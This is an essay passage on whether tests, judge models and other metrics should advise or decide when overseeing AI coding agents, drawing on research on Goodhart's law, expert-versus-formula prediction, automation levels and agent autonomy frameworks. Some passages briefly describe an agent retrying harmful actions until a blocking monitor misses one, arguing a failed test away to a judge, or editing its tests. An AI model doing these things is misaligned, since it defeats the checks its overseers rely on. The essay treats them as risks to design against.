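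The argument is stronger if large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows that selection keeps improving the true value if the errors have light tails, which means that very large ones are extremely rare. But if the errors are independent of the value and their tails are sufficiently heavier than the value's, raising the threshold far enough makes the selected work no better on average than work chosen at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse case, in which the largest errors are so common compared with the largest values that, among the top scores, higher scores go with lower values.

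These results assume that the error does not depend on the quality of the work, which seems unlikely for a judge model. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that strong selection can then do harm even when large errors are very rare. A counterexample in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows how such dependence can make high scores misleading. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The metric is exact for very good and very bad work, but has a standard error of 2 for anything within 1 of the average. Work with a true value of 6 almost never occurs, but ordinary work occasionally scores 6 by luck. Nearly all the work with that score is therefore ordinary, even though the metric is exact for excellent work.

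A threshold cannot correct for this unless the company knows how the metric behaves near the top, where it has the fewest examples. An engineer who inspects the winning version adds useful evidence if the engineer's errors are unrelated to the judge model's. In the simple case with equal variances, suppose the winner scores 2 and a second, equally noisy inspection scores it 0. The best estimate of its value then falls from 1 to about 0.67. A second automated test with independent errors would lower the estimate by the same amount, so the argument supports an independent check, whether by a person or an automated test.

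### Facts outside the metric

No test in the billing migration covers the unwritten rule about rounding yen invoices. If the tests are advisory, an engineer who remembers the rule can stop the merge without first writing a test for it. The engineer can also consider a customer's audit next week or a colleague's doubts about the rollback script, and can explain the decision afterwards to the people it affected.

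Universities have long disputed whether numbers should replace this kind of judgement. The first of ten principles in the Leiden Manifesto, published in *Nature* in 2015 by Diana Hicks, Paul Wouters and colleagues, is that quantitative evaluation should support expert assessment. The manifesto accepts that numbers can correct biases in peer review, but says assessors should make the decision and remain responsible for it. It also asks institutions to let researchers check the data about them, and to revise indicators regularly because people change their behaviour in response to them.

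The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which came out of a 2012 meeting of cell biologists, is stricter about one metric, the journal impact factor. This is roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. Organizations that sign DORA agree not to use it as a measure of an individual article's quality or in decisions about hiring, promotion or funding. A few heavily cited papers can account for much of a journal's average, so the figure is a poor guide to any one article.

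Suppose a hiring committee is comparing two biologists. Lee's main paper has 4 citations and appeared in a journal with an impact factor of 30. Okafor's has 60 citations and appeared in a journal with an impact factor of 5. Under DORA, the committee would disregard both impact factors. Under the Leiden principles, it could consider the citations, after allowing for each paper's age and field, but it would still read the papers. It might find that many of the 60 citations point out the same mistake in Okafor's paper, and it could take that into account even if nobody had foreseen the possibility and written a rule for it.

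Neither document reports an experiment on whether committees that follow it make better appointments. They show that a profession with long experience of metrics has endorsed the advisory position, which is some evidence in its favour, but researchers also have an interest in being judged by other researchers. The comparison with agents is also imperfect, because a committee can spend a day on two candidates, while an engineer may have ten minutes to review thousands of lines that an agent changed overnight. In that time, "expert assessment" may amount to reading the test results and the agent's summary.

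The ability to weigh facts outside the metric is a better reason for requiring a person's approval than accountability is. A manager who sets an automatic merging rule can answer for the mistakes it predictably causes, even if nobody looked at the particular case. An engineer who signs off without looking is named in the record but contributes no judgement. A reviewer who does look can consider facts that the rule's author did not foresee, which is a reason to require one even if people are slower and less consistent than tests. This reason fails if the reviewer doesn't examine the case, or has lost the skill to judge code after months of rarely reading any.

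### AI that advises without acting

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied a similar idea to AI as a whole. His critique of the Singularity Institute, an organization that studied the dangers of advanced AI, distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI. Both would calculate which action best served some objective, given the available data. The agent would carry out that action, while the tool would show its user the calculation, the likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route that the driver is free to ignore.

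The two systems can perform the same calculation, but one produces an advisory plan and the other a decisive one. Keeping the plan advisory protects the user to the extent that the user can find what is wrong with it. A driver can see that a route crosses a closed bridge, but few people could spot a harmful step in thousands of lines of code, particularly if the system that wrote the plan also wrote the summary.

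The best-known reply is Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". Gwern expected users to prefer systems that act over tools that only give advice, for two reasons. A company that lets its system act will be faster and cheaper than one whose system has to wait for a person to read and approve its advice. A system that can choose which experiments to run, which data to collect and where to use its computing time will also learn more, and so become more capable, than one that only answers questions about data it has been given.

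The commercial prediction has held up well. By 2026 OpenAI was selling an agent whose goals users need not monitor, and its competitors had similar commands. But Gwern's argument is about what people will adopt, and it does not settle whether the tool would have been safer. It does show that a purely advisory system has disadvantages that will tempt a company under competitive pressure to give it up. The size of these disadvantages depends on the decision. If an engineer had to approve every test run in the migration, the agent would spend most of the night waiting, but approving the deletion of the old service would delay only one step at the end.

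In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of a system that does not act, in a paper on what they call "Scientist AI". One part of the system would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The designers want the system to have no goals of its own. It would try to explain what people write, as evidence about the world, instead of learning to imitate or please them. This is meant to avoid the problem with incentives, since the system would gain nothing from any particular answer. The main uncertainty is whether training can produce a predictor with no stake in its answers.

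Bengio and colleagues would also use the predictor to control agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the software would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. A person would choose the threshold, but nobody would have to review each case. Even a leading proposal for non-agentic AI would therefore let an automated estimate determine when an agent is stopped.

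Giving a signal the power to block is easier to defend than giving it the power to release or delete, because a mistaken block usually leaves the previous state intact. A blocking signal is still vulnerable to selection, because an agent can submit different versions of a harmful action until one gets through. If the predictor misses a harmful action 1% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With four attempts, the default Hermes allows before it pauses for a person, the chance is about 4%. The company would therefore need to limit the number of attempts as well as choose the threshold, and have someone review what the agent was trying to do once it reached the limit.

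## The case for letting the metric decide

The case for keeping metrics advisory depends on the reviewer improving on the score. If an engineer spends ten minutes reviewing the billing migration and makes a worse decision than they would have by following the tests alone, the company gets a later and worse result. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with fixed rules since the mid-twentieth century, and the case for decisive metrics starts from their findings.

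### Experts and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compares two ways of using a file of facts to predict something, such as whether a prisoner applying for parole will commit another crime. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the file over, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In the statistical method, which later writers call mechanical, an equation calculates the prediction from the facts. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that had tried both methods. In all but one, the equation did about as well as the experts or better.

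Both methods are ways of combining facts, and people can still supply some of those facts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, include interviewers' ratings among the data that an equation might use. In the migration, an engineer could rate the rollback script from 1 to 5, and the company could feed that rating into a fixed rule along with the test results.

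*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinicians. Roughly half of the studies were therefore close to ties.

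A tie is a good result for the equation, because it takes almost no effort to use once someone has built it, while an expert has to read every file. But an average advantage of 10% is modest, and it doesn't show that any particular equation is accurate enough to act on. Even so, the philosophers Bishop and Trout think experts would sometimes do better to hand over their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve", though they add that finding the formula takes expertise. On this view, an engineer's knowledge of billing is more useful for writing the tests than for second-guessing them.

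Equations do well partly because they give the same answer whenever the facts are the same. People can easily be less consistent. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with the example of parole in Pennsylvania, where a recommendation from prison staff went to a case analyst and then to an interviewer. Each of them could give a fact more weight in one case than in the next.

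This kind of variation lowers accuracy even for someone who weighs the facts correctly on average. Suppose the best combination of the facts has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and a reviewer's opinion equals that combination plus random variation. If the random part has half the variance of the sound part, then:

correlation of the opinion with the outcome = 0.5 / √(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

The reviewer has all the information the equation uses but still predicts less well than the equation does. Averaging the opinions of four such reviewers would bring the figure back up to 0.47 if their errors were independent, but it would cost four times as much.

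### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule an equation. In his best-known example, an equation predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the person using it knows that he has just broken his leg. That fact isn't in the equation, nobody doubts it, and it almost guarantees that he will stay at home. The biographical article *Paul E. Meehl* also reports his view that mental health professionals rarely have evidence this clear, so they can rarely justify setting aside a valid prediction.

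In the migration, the unwritten rule about rounding yen invoices is a broken-leg case. An engineer who remembers it can be nearly certain that the tests have missed something. A feeling that the code looks careless is much weaker evidence, since careless-looking code often works.

People who may override a rule tend to do so both when they know something the rule misses and when they have only a hunch. Imagine ten migrations in which a reviewer disagrees with the tests. In one, the reviewer knows about something like the rounding rule, and the tests are wrong. In the other nine, the reviewer has only a hunch, and the tests are right 80% of the time.

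| Policy | Correct decisions out of ten, on average |
|---|---|
| Always follow the tests | 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 |
| Override the tests every time | 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 |
| Override only for the known fact | 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 |

The last policy is the best, but it requires a reviewer who can tell when they only have a hunch. If the company doubts that its reviewers can do this, it is better off following the tests every time. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a reviewer could justify more overrides if a false completion would do much more harm than a delay.

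### Managers who overrode a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined how managers used this freedom at 15 firms that were hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. The rating was advisory, as the firms encouraged managers to consider it but let them hire whomever they preferred.

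The test contained useful information. Workers hired after the firms introduced it stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first several weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted one exception for each pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated person over the higher-rated one, and divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. That yellow applicant was hired over seven greens, which makes seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made 40, the maximum, so the exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

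Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% to 7% shorter tenure. The test lengthened tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

These managers might have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign of this. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer than the yellow did, and that estimate is too noisy to be conclusive.

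The study was not an experiment, and its main weakness is that the data show who started work but not who received an offer. A manager whose green applicants had all declined would look like one who had ignored them. Hoffman and colleagues found similar results when they kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. Another limit is that the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. An engineer who has to answer the phone when invoices fail does get that chance, and may well make better exceptions to a metric.

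The results support limiting overrides more directly than abolishing them, since a firm that allowed no exceptions would lose the good ones too. Hoffman and colleagues point to theoretical work by Alexander Frankel, who found conditions under which a firm should cap the number of exceptions. A software company could give each engineer a few overrides a quarter, which would encourage engineers to save them for cases like the rounding rule.

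### Bail and the missing outcomes

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make that prediction and asked how well it would have done in the judges' place.

Past records can settle only part of this question. If the algorithm would have jailed someone the judge released, the records show what that person did next. But if it would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done. The judge might have had a good reason for jailing them that isn't in the data, such as their behaviour in court.

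Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences between judges. Courts assign many cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge with similar cases releases 80. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and selects the ten riskiest for jail. This also leaves 80 people free, so the researchers can compare their crimes with those of the 80 released by the strict judge. The comparison assumes that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at noticing what the records leave out.

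In a simulation with cases from New York City, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to about 42% without increasing crime. After training the algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a key problem was judges treating noise as signal. This fits the argument about consistency, although a simulation cannot show what would happen once a court adopted the algorithm and lawyers adapted to it.

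A company that lets tests decide which code gets merged will have a similar gap in its records. Customers will complain about bad code that passed, but nobody will learn whether the code that failed would have worked. The company could fill the gap by asking engineers to examine a random sample of the code that failed.

### Decisions that cannot wait for a person

A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness, or lose track of which way is up, and fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Earlier safety systems warned the pilot, which did not help if the pilot was unconscious. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that false alarms could also make pilots distrust the warnings, and that even a pilot who believed one might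 respond wrongly.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it constantly calculates the path a recovery would follow and compares it with a profile of the terrain ahead. As soon as the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, as Thuloweit describes in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

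The designers deliberately made the system act late. They ranked "do no harm" first among their principles, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding the ground third. To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. A recovery that began after that point would not seem like a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" was the designers' name for the time between that point and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground.

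Testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by autumn 2010, according to Air Combat Command. The US Air Force began using the system in 2014. In May 2016 a trainee passed out over the south-western United States. When he woke to hear his instructor saying "recover", the aircraft had already begun to roll upright. Fighter Sweep describes one student's rescue in which the recovery began at 8,760 feet, with the aircraft travelling at 652 knots, or about 1,100 feet a second.

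Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli subsidiary gave the same figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would install it. The developers keep this count themselves, and some of the pilots might have recovered unaided, but no warning could have helped a pilot who was unconscious throughout.

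Pilots wanted the final say, so the test team at first let them override the system at all times, but testing changed the team's mind. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, quotes the engineer Mark Skoog as saying that even the slightest override in the wrong direction would take the aircraft below its minimum safe height. The system in service still has an override, and pilots can also switch the whole system off.

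The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a limit that cuts off its access. Suppose the billing agent starts deleting customer records at 3 a.m., at a rate of 500 a second. A rule that blocks further deletions after the first 100 would take effect within a fifth of a second. An engineer who took five minutes to respond to an alert would find 150,000 records gone. Marking the migration as complete is not as urgent, so speed is no reason to let the tests decide whether it is complete.

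### What a decisive check offers the owner of an agent

People give agents long tasks so that they can do other work, and an agent that asks permission at every step defeats that purpose. It also uses up the attention that careful decisions need. If the migration produces 40 requests for approval and the engineer has an hour, each request gets 90 seconds. If fixed checks settle 38 of them, the engineer can spend half an hour on each of the other two, the merge and the deletion of the old service. Decisive metrics for routine steps can therefore make human review of the remaining steps more thorough.

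An agent also cannot change the result of a fixed check by arguing. If a test fails and the agent writes a fluent explanation of why the failure doesn't matter, a tired engineer or a judge model might accept it, because both respond to what the agent writes. But the explanation cannot change the exit code of a shell command in Hermes, though the company still has to stop the agent from editing the tests.

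Companies can test a rule before relying on it, much as Kleinberg and colleagues ran their algorithm on old cases. A company could apply a proposed merging rule to its last 200 migrations, see which ones the rule would have accepted, and count how many of those later broke. If the rule missed a type of error, the company could correct it once for all later migrations. An engineer's judgement is harder to test this way, since the engineer may remember the old cases and a colleague might decide them differently.

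### Objections to decisive metrics

An equation predicts only the outcome its designers chose. Hoffman and colleagues could measure tenure and some workers' output, but a manager might also have cared whether a worker was pleasant to customers. A judge might release a defendant partly because they have young children, and a comparison based on crime alone would count this against the judge. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that anyone using such a tool must be clear about which outcomes matter. Supporters of decisive metrics can reply that a company should measure more outcomes, and that reviewers who believe they are weighing everything may mostly be adding noise. This reply is good when people can list what they want, but weaker for the migration, where the rounding rule is missing from the tests because nobody thought of it.

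Conditions can also change after a rule is tested. The hiring test was fairly robust to such changes, since its ratings predicted tenure across locations with widely different average tenures and exception rates. But a company can replace its coding agent with a new model overnight, and the new model may make mistakes that none of the tests cover. The agent is also trying to pass the tests, whereas the terrain below an F-16 does not adapt to the collision system. After each change of model, the company would need to remeasure the rule's error rate by having the new agent repeat some old migrations.

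People also worry that an automatic decision leaves nobody to appeal to. A customer with a wrong invoice needs someone who can correct it. But a company can let a rule decide first and have a person hear complaints afterwards. That person would see only the few cases in which somebody had a specific reason to object, which are the cases most likely to contain a broken leg. This arrangement suits a merge, which an engineer can usually reverse, but not the deletion of the old service, because a successful appeal cannot restore the deleted data.

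### Which signals the argument covers

The research on equations supports letting a signal decide if it gives the same answer for the same facts and someone has compared its past answers with what happened later. A program that runs last month's invoices through both billing services and compares the totals meets the first condition immediately, and could meet the second once the company has used it on enough migrations. The 142 tests should also give repeatable results, but nobody will know how well a perfect pass rate predicts a working service until someone counts how often migrations that passed every test went wrong.

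A judge model works more like Meehl's clinicians than like his equations, even though its verdict looks like a metric. It reads mixed evidence and forms an overall impression without fixed weights, and it may reach a different verdict if the agent words its report differently. The success of simple equations is therefore no reason to make the model's verdict decisive. If anything, that success suggests asking the model narrower questions, such as whether each requirement has a test, and combining the answers with a fixed rule that the company has checked against past migrations. The same applies when the working model in Codex declares its work complete.

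The argument from speed applies to rules that stop an agent when a person would be too late to intervene. Such a rule can be worth having even if it is often wrong, provided that a mistaken stop does little harm. For example, releasing the new code or deleting the old service can usually wait until morning.

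## Assigning authority by stage and level of automation

In the billing migration, a fixed rule can restart the agent at 3 a.m. more cheaply than an engineer can, but the merge benefits from someone who remembers how the old service rounds yen invoices. People who take the middle position would therefore give a metric decisive authority over some steps and not others. They could divide the steps by function, for example by letting software analyse the code by itself but not choose what happens next. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have proposed such divisions since the 1950s, and designers of AI agents now borrow from them.

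### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles. The operator could move the vehicle's arm directly or tell a computer to take a nut off a bolt, taking back control if something went wrong. They proposed a ten-level scale to describe such arrangements. The table paraphrases the version that later researchers usually cite and applies it to the merge.

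| Level | What the computer does | The merge in the billing migration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The engineer reads the code and merges it by hand |
| 2 | Lists the options | The screen shows "merge", "send back" and "wait" |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen drops "wait" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends merging. **Advice ends here** |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The engineer clicks "approve" and the software merges. **Approval triggers the action** |
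| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The software merges at 9 a.m. if nobody objects. **Silence counts as consent** |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The software merges overnight and sends a message. **From here on, the machine acts first** |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked | The merge appears in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it decides to | The software reports only merges that it classes as unusual |
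| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The engineer has no part in the merge |

A signal at levels 2 to 4 is advisory. At level 5 a person still decides, since nothing merges until the engineer clicks, but agreeing takes much less effort than merging by hand. At level 6 the signal is decisive, because the merge happens unless somebody acts. The protection the veto gives depends on the time allowed and on whether the notice reaches anyone. If the software sends its notice at 2 a.m. and merges at 6 a.m., a nominally level 6 arrangement probably operates at level 7.

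Levels 7 to 10 all give the computer the same authority over the merge but differ in what the person learns afterwards. That difference matters because an engineer who hears about a bad merge the same morning can reverse it before the month's invoices go out.

The scale has no level for a computer's veto over a person, which is how a required check on GitHub works. Level 6 covers only a person's veto over the computer. To place the check on the scale, a designer has to treat "block the merge" as a separate action. The software then blocks at level 7, while the merge itself may stay at level 5 or even level 1.

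### Four stages of work

A single level of automation is also a poor description of a system that does several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, a program might use them to make a diagnosis and recommend a drug, and a pump might deliver the drug. The hospital can set the level separately for each stage, so it can fully automate diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor alone.

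The next table applies the stages to one possible arrangement for the migration. The ten levels describe decisions and actions, so they fit the last two stages best.

| Step in the migration | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Running the 142 tests and saving the output | Gathering | Fully automatic |
| Calculating the pass rate | Analysing | Fully automatic |
| The judge model's verdict that the goal is met | Analysing | Fully automatic |
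| Starting another round after a failed test | Choosing and carrying out | 7 |
| Marking the goal complete after a full pass and a "done" | Choosing and carrying out | 7 |
| Recommending a merge | Choosing | 4 |
| Merging after the engineer clicks "approve" | Carrying out | 5 |
| Deleting the old service | Choosing and carrying out | 1 |

The pass rate itself has no level on the scale, since the levels belong to the rules that the company attaches to it.

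A small change in wording can move a signal from one stage to the next. A judge model that returns "all requirements have evidence" has analysed the work, while one that returns "ready to merge" has recommended an action, though both may have read the same transcript. Some products combine the stages. In Codex, the working model assesses its own work and closes the goal with a single status call, so a person has no chance to decide whether to act on the assessment.

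### What eighteen experiments found

Dividing authority by stage makes most sense if people cope differently with automated analysis and automated choice. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the prediction that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails, partly because people lose track of what the system is doing. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. The main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a later stage, or a higher level within a stage, as more automation.

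The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as the time taken to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, so the researchers compared rankings. They ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, and gave tied ranks where a difference wasn't statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which without ties is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / number of pairs

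Suppose an experiment has three versions, and people do worst with the least automated, best with the middle one and second best with the most automated. Performance rises with automation in two of the three pairs and falls in one, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. For performance and awareness, +1 means that every step up in automation improved the result, and −1 means that every step made it worse. For workload, a negative value is a benefit because it means that more automation reduced the load on people.

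| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a complete breakdown, when people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine work is the clearest result. The loss after a breakdown is also statistically significant. The awareness result barely reaches significance, and the workload result narrowly misses it. Because the method uses ranks, it measures how consistent an effect was but not how large.

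The harm seemed to appear mainly when automation went from analysis to choosing an action. Six of the experiments compared automation on both sides of that boundary, and the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people who choose the action themselves stay more aware of the situation and can therefore take over more easily. They recommend keeping people involved in the choice wherever a takeover would matter.

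If this is right, the important boundary for the engineer is between showing evidence and recommending an action, which comes before the boundary between advisory and decisive signals. A screen that reads "142 of 142 tests passed" and one that reads "merge" are both advisory, but the second recommends an action, and the engineer may then examine the code less closely than someone who had to work out what the results meant. A company that wants the signal to remain advisory in practice might therefore show the engineer the evidence without a recommendation.

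The evidence for the boundary is thin, however. The figure of −0.90 comes from the only two of the six experiments that measured what happened after a breakdown, and both used students.

A breakdown also differs from a false completion because somebody has to take over the task. If a test suite passes code that produces wrong invoices, everything appears to work and nobody is asked to take over. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, so the awareness figure of −0.29 is closer to the company's problem than the breakdown figures are.

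### Whether the results apply to complex work

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results apply to experienced people doing complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants who weren't students, and their results show no consistent pattern. Airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked. Military personnel planning drone routes did worse, although the task was outside their expertise. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, and another group of military personnel showed none on the two measures available.

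Jamieson and Skraaning also tested four degrees of automation in a system that guided licensed operators through procedures in a full nuclear control-room simulator. More automation had no detectable effect on performance or workload, and the operators' awareness improved.

Wickens and colleagues accept that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in realistic settings, but object to the nuclear experiment on five grounds. The most important is that a valve in the plant failed while the automated procedures kept working. An operator with a good automated guide might well handle a stuck valve better, but the prediction concerns what happens when the guide itself fails, for example by recommending the wrong step.

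The same distinction matters for the migration. If the new code miscalculates tax and a test catches the error, the service is faulty but the signal works, and more automation probably helps. If the test misses the error, the signal has failed, and evidence from faults that it catches cannot show how well engineers will cope.

Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important rather than their current values. The experiment had no measure of routine performance and, with eight crews per condition, may have been too small to detect a difference. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, as the prediction implies.

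Jamieson and Skraaning answered these objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. On the evidence above, Wickens and colleagues seem right that the nuclear experiment was not a good test of the prediction, but evidence from real workplaces is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open. A company should therefore treat the boundary between analysis and choice as a reasonable starting point and check how its own engineers perform.

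### Problems with the scale itself

Some critics object to describing work by levels of automation, regardless of the experimental results. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who design systems in which people and robots work together, argue that the scale leaves out the human's work and how the human and the machine depend on each other. They propose that designers go through the task step by step, asking who or what can do each part and what help would be needed.

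At level 5, the engineer approves the deletion of the old billing service and the software carries it out. The level doesn't specify what information the engineer and the agent need from each other. The engineer needs to see whether any customer still uses the service, and the agent needs the engineer to tell it about a contract that requires the old records. Two companies could both operate at level 5, one with this information on the approval screen and one with only a button, and the first would be much more likely to stop a mistaken deletion.

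People who run complex systems have also found levels of automation awkward to use. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had trained their pilots with explicit levels. Several gave them up, because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit on a single scale. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

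A goal tracker has the same difficulty. In the arrangement above, the software starts a round on its own, waits for approval before it merges and has no part in the deletion, so an average level would describe none of these. This is a good reason to set a level for each state change rather than one for the agent. The ten levels still help a designer notice, for example, that "the engineer can object" might mean either level 5 or level 6.

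### The user's role as a measure of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, adapted the idea for agents built on language models. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name five levels after the user's role:

| Role | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
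| Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent, and can take over |
| Consultant | Gives directions and preferences while the agent plans and acts |
| Approver | Supplies missing credentials, resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions |
| Observer | Watches the activity log, with only an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose the level independently of what the agent can do. Their example is an agent asked to write a report on the economic effects of generative AI, with the same tools at each level. When the user is a consultant, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. When the user is an approver, the agent picks a format and asks only for confirmation.

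These roles define the human's part more clearly than the ten levels do. But in the migration, the engineer is close to an observer while the rounds run overnight and becomes an approver at the merge. The approver role covers "consequential" actions, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have trouble identifying them. They also leave open how to keep approvers from approving actions without reviewing them.

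They propose that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. For the billing company, this would prevent a new model from automatically inheriting the old one's permissions.

Feng and colleagues suggest using an "assisted evaluation" to find out which level fits an agent. Testers first run the agent without help. If its pass rate falls below a chosen threshold, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on until the pass rate reaches the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 90% and the agent passes 82% of tasks alone, 86% with approvals and 93% with consultation, the testers would assign it the consultant level.

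This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to reach a pass rate, which is useful to know but does not establish how much freedom the agent should have. An agent that passes 95% of tasks alone would count as fully autonomous whether its failures were badly formatted reports or deleted customer records. If a certifier used the result to set permissions without further review, the pass rate would become a decisive signal for every later use of the agent. That seems inconsistent with the argument that autonomy and capability are separate choices.

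### Capability as a ceiling on permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil keep the two apart more strictly. They rate each agent twice on five-point scales.

| Level | What the agent can do | What the company may permit | Person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | A single task that a person starts | Hands on |
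| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommendations, with people carrying them out | Instructions on |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a set task | Action under supervision | Eyes on |
| 4 | Plan open-ended work from a goal | Action within fixed limits, without approval of each step | Mind on |
| 5 | Run an operation independently | Decisions within policies set in advance | Mind off |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of automation the company can permit. They then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, based on the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. If it is still too high at level 1, the developers have to redesign the application. An adequate capability rating is therefore required for a given level but does not guarantee permission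 to use it.

ExxonMobil has deployed one such system to find and repair gaps in data from drilling sensors. The system can plan a repair from a general request, so the reviewers rated its capability at 4. But they permitted only level 3, because a badly planned repair can corrupt other data that depends on the result. A person monitors the system and approves consequential repairs.

Another system helps engineers with oil-field work that involves about 20,000 written reports a year. The reviewers rated it at 3 but allowed it only to advise, at level 2. Its conclusions are hard to check against an independent record, and the company cannot undo a decision once a crew has installed equipment of the wrong size in a well. The two cases explain the reviewers' reasoning, but Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation of the framework to future work, so it is unclear whether the lower levels prevented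 any accidents.

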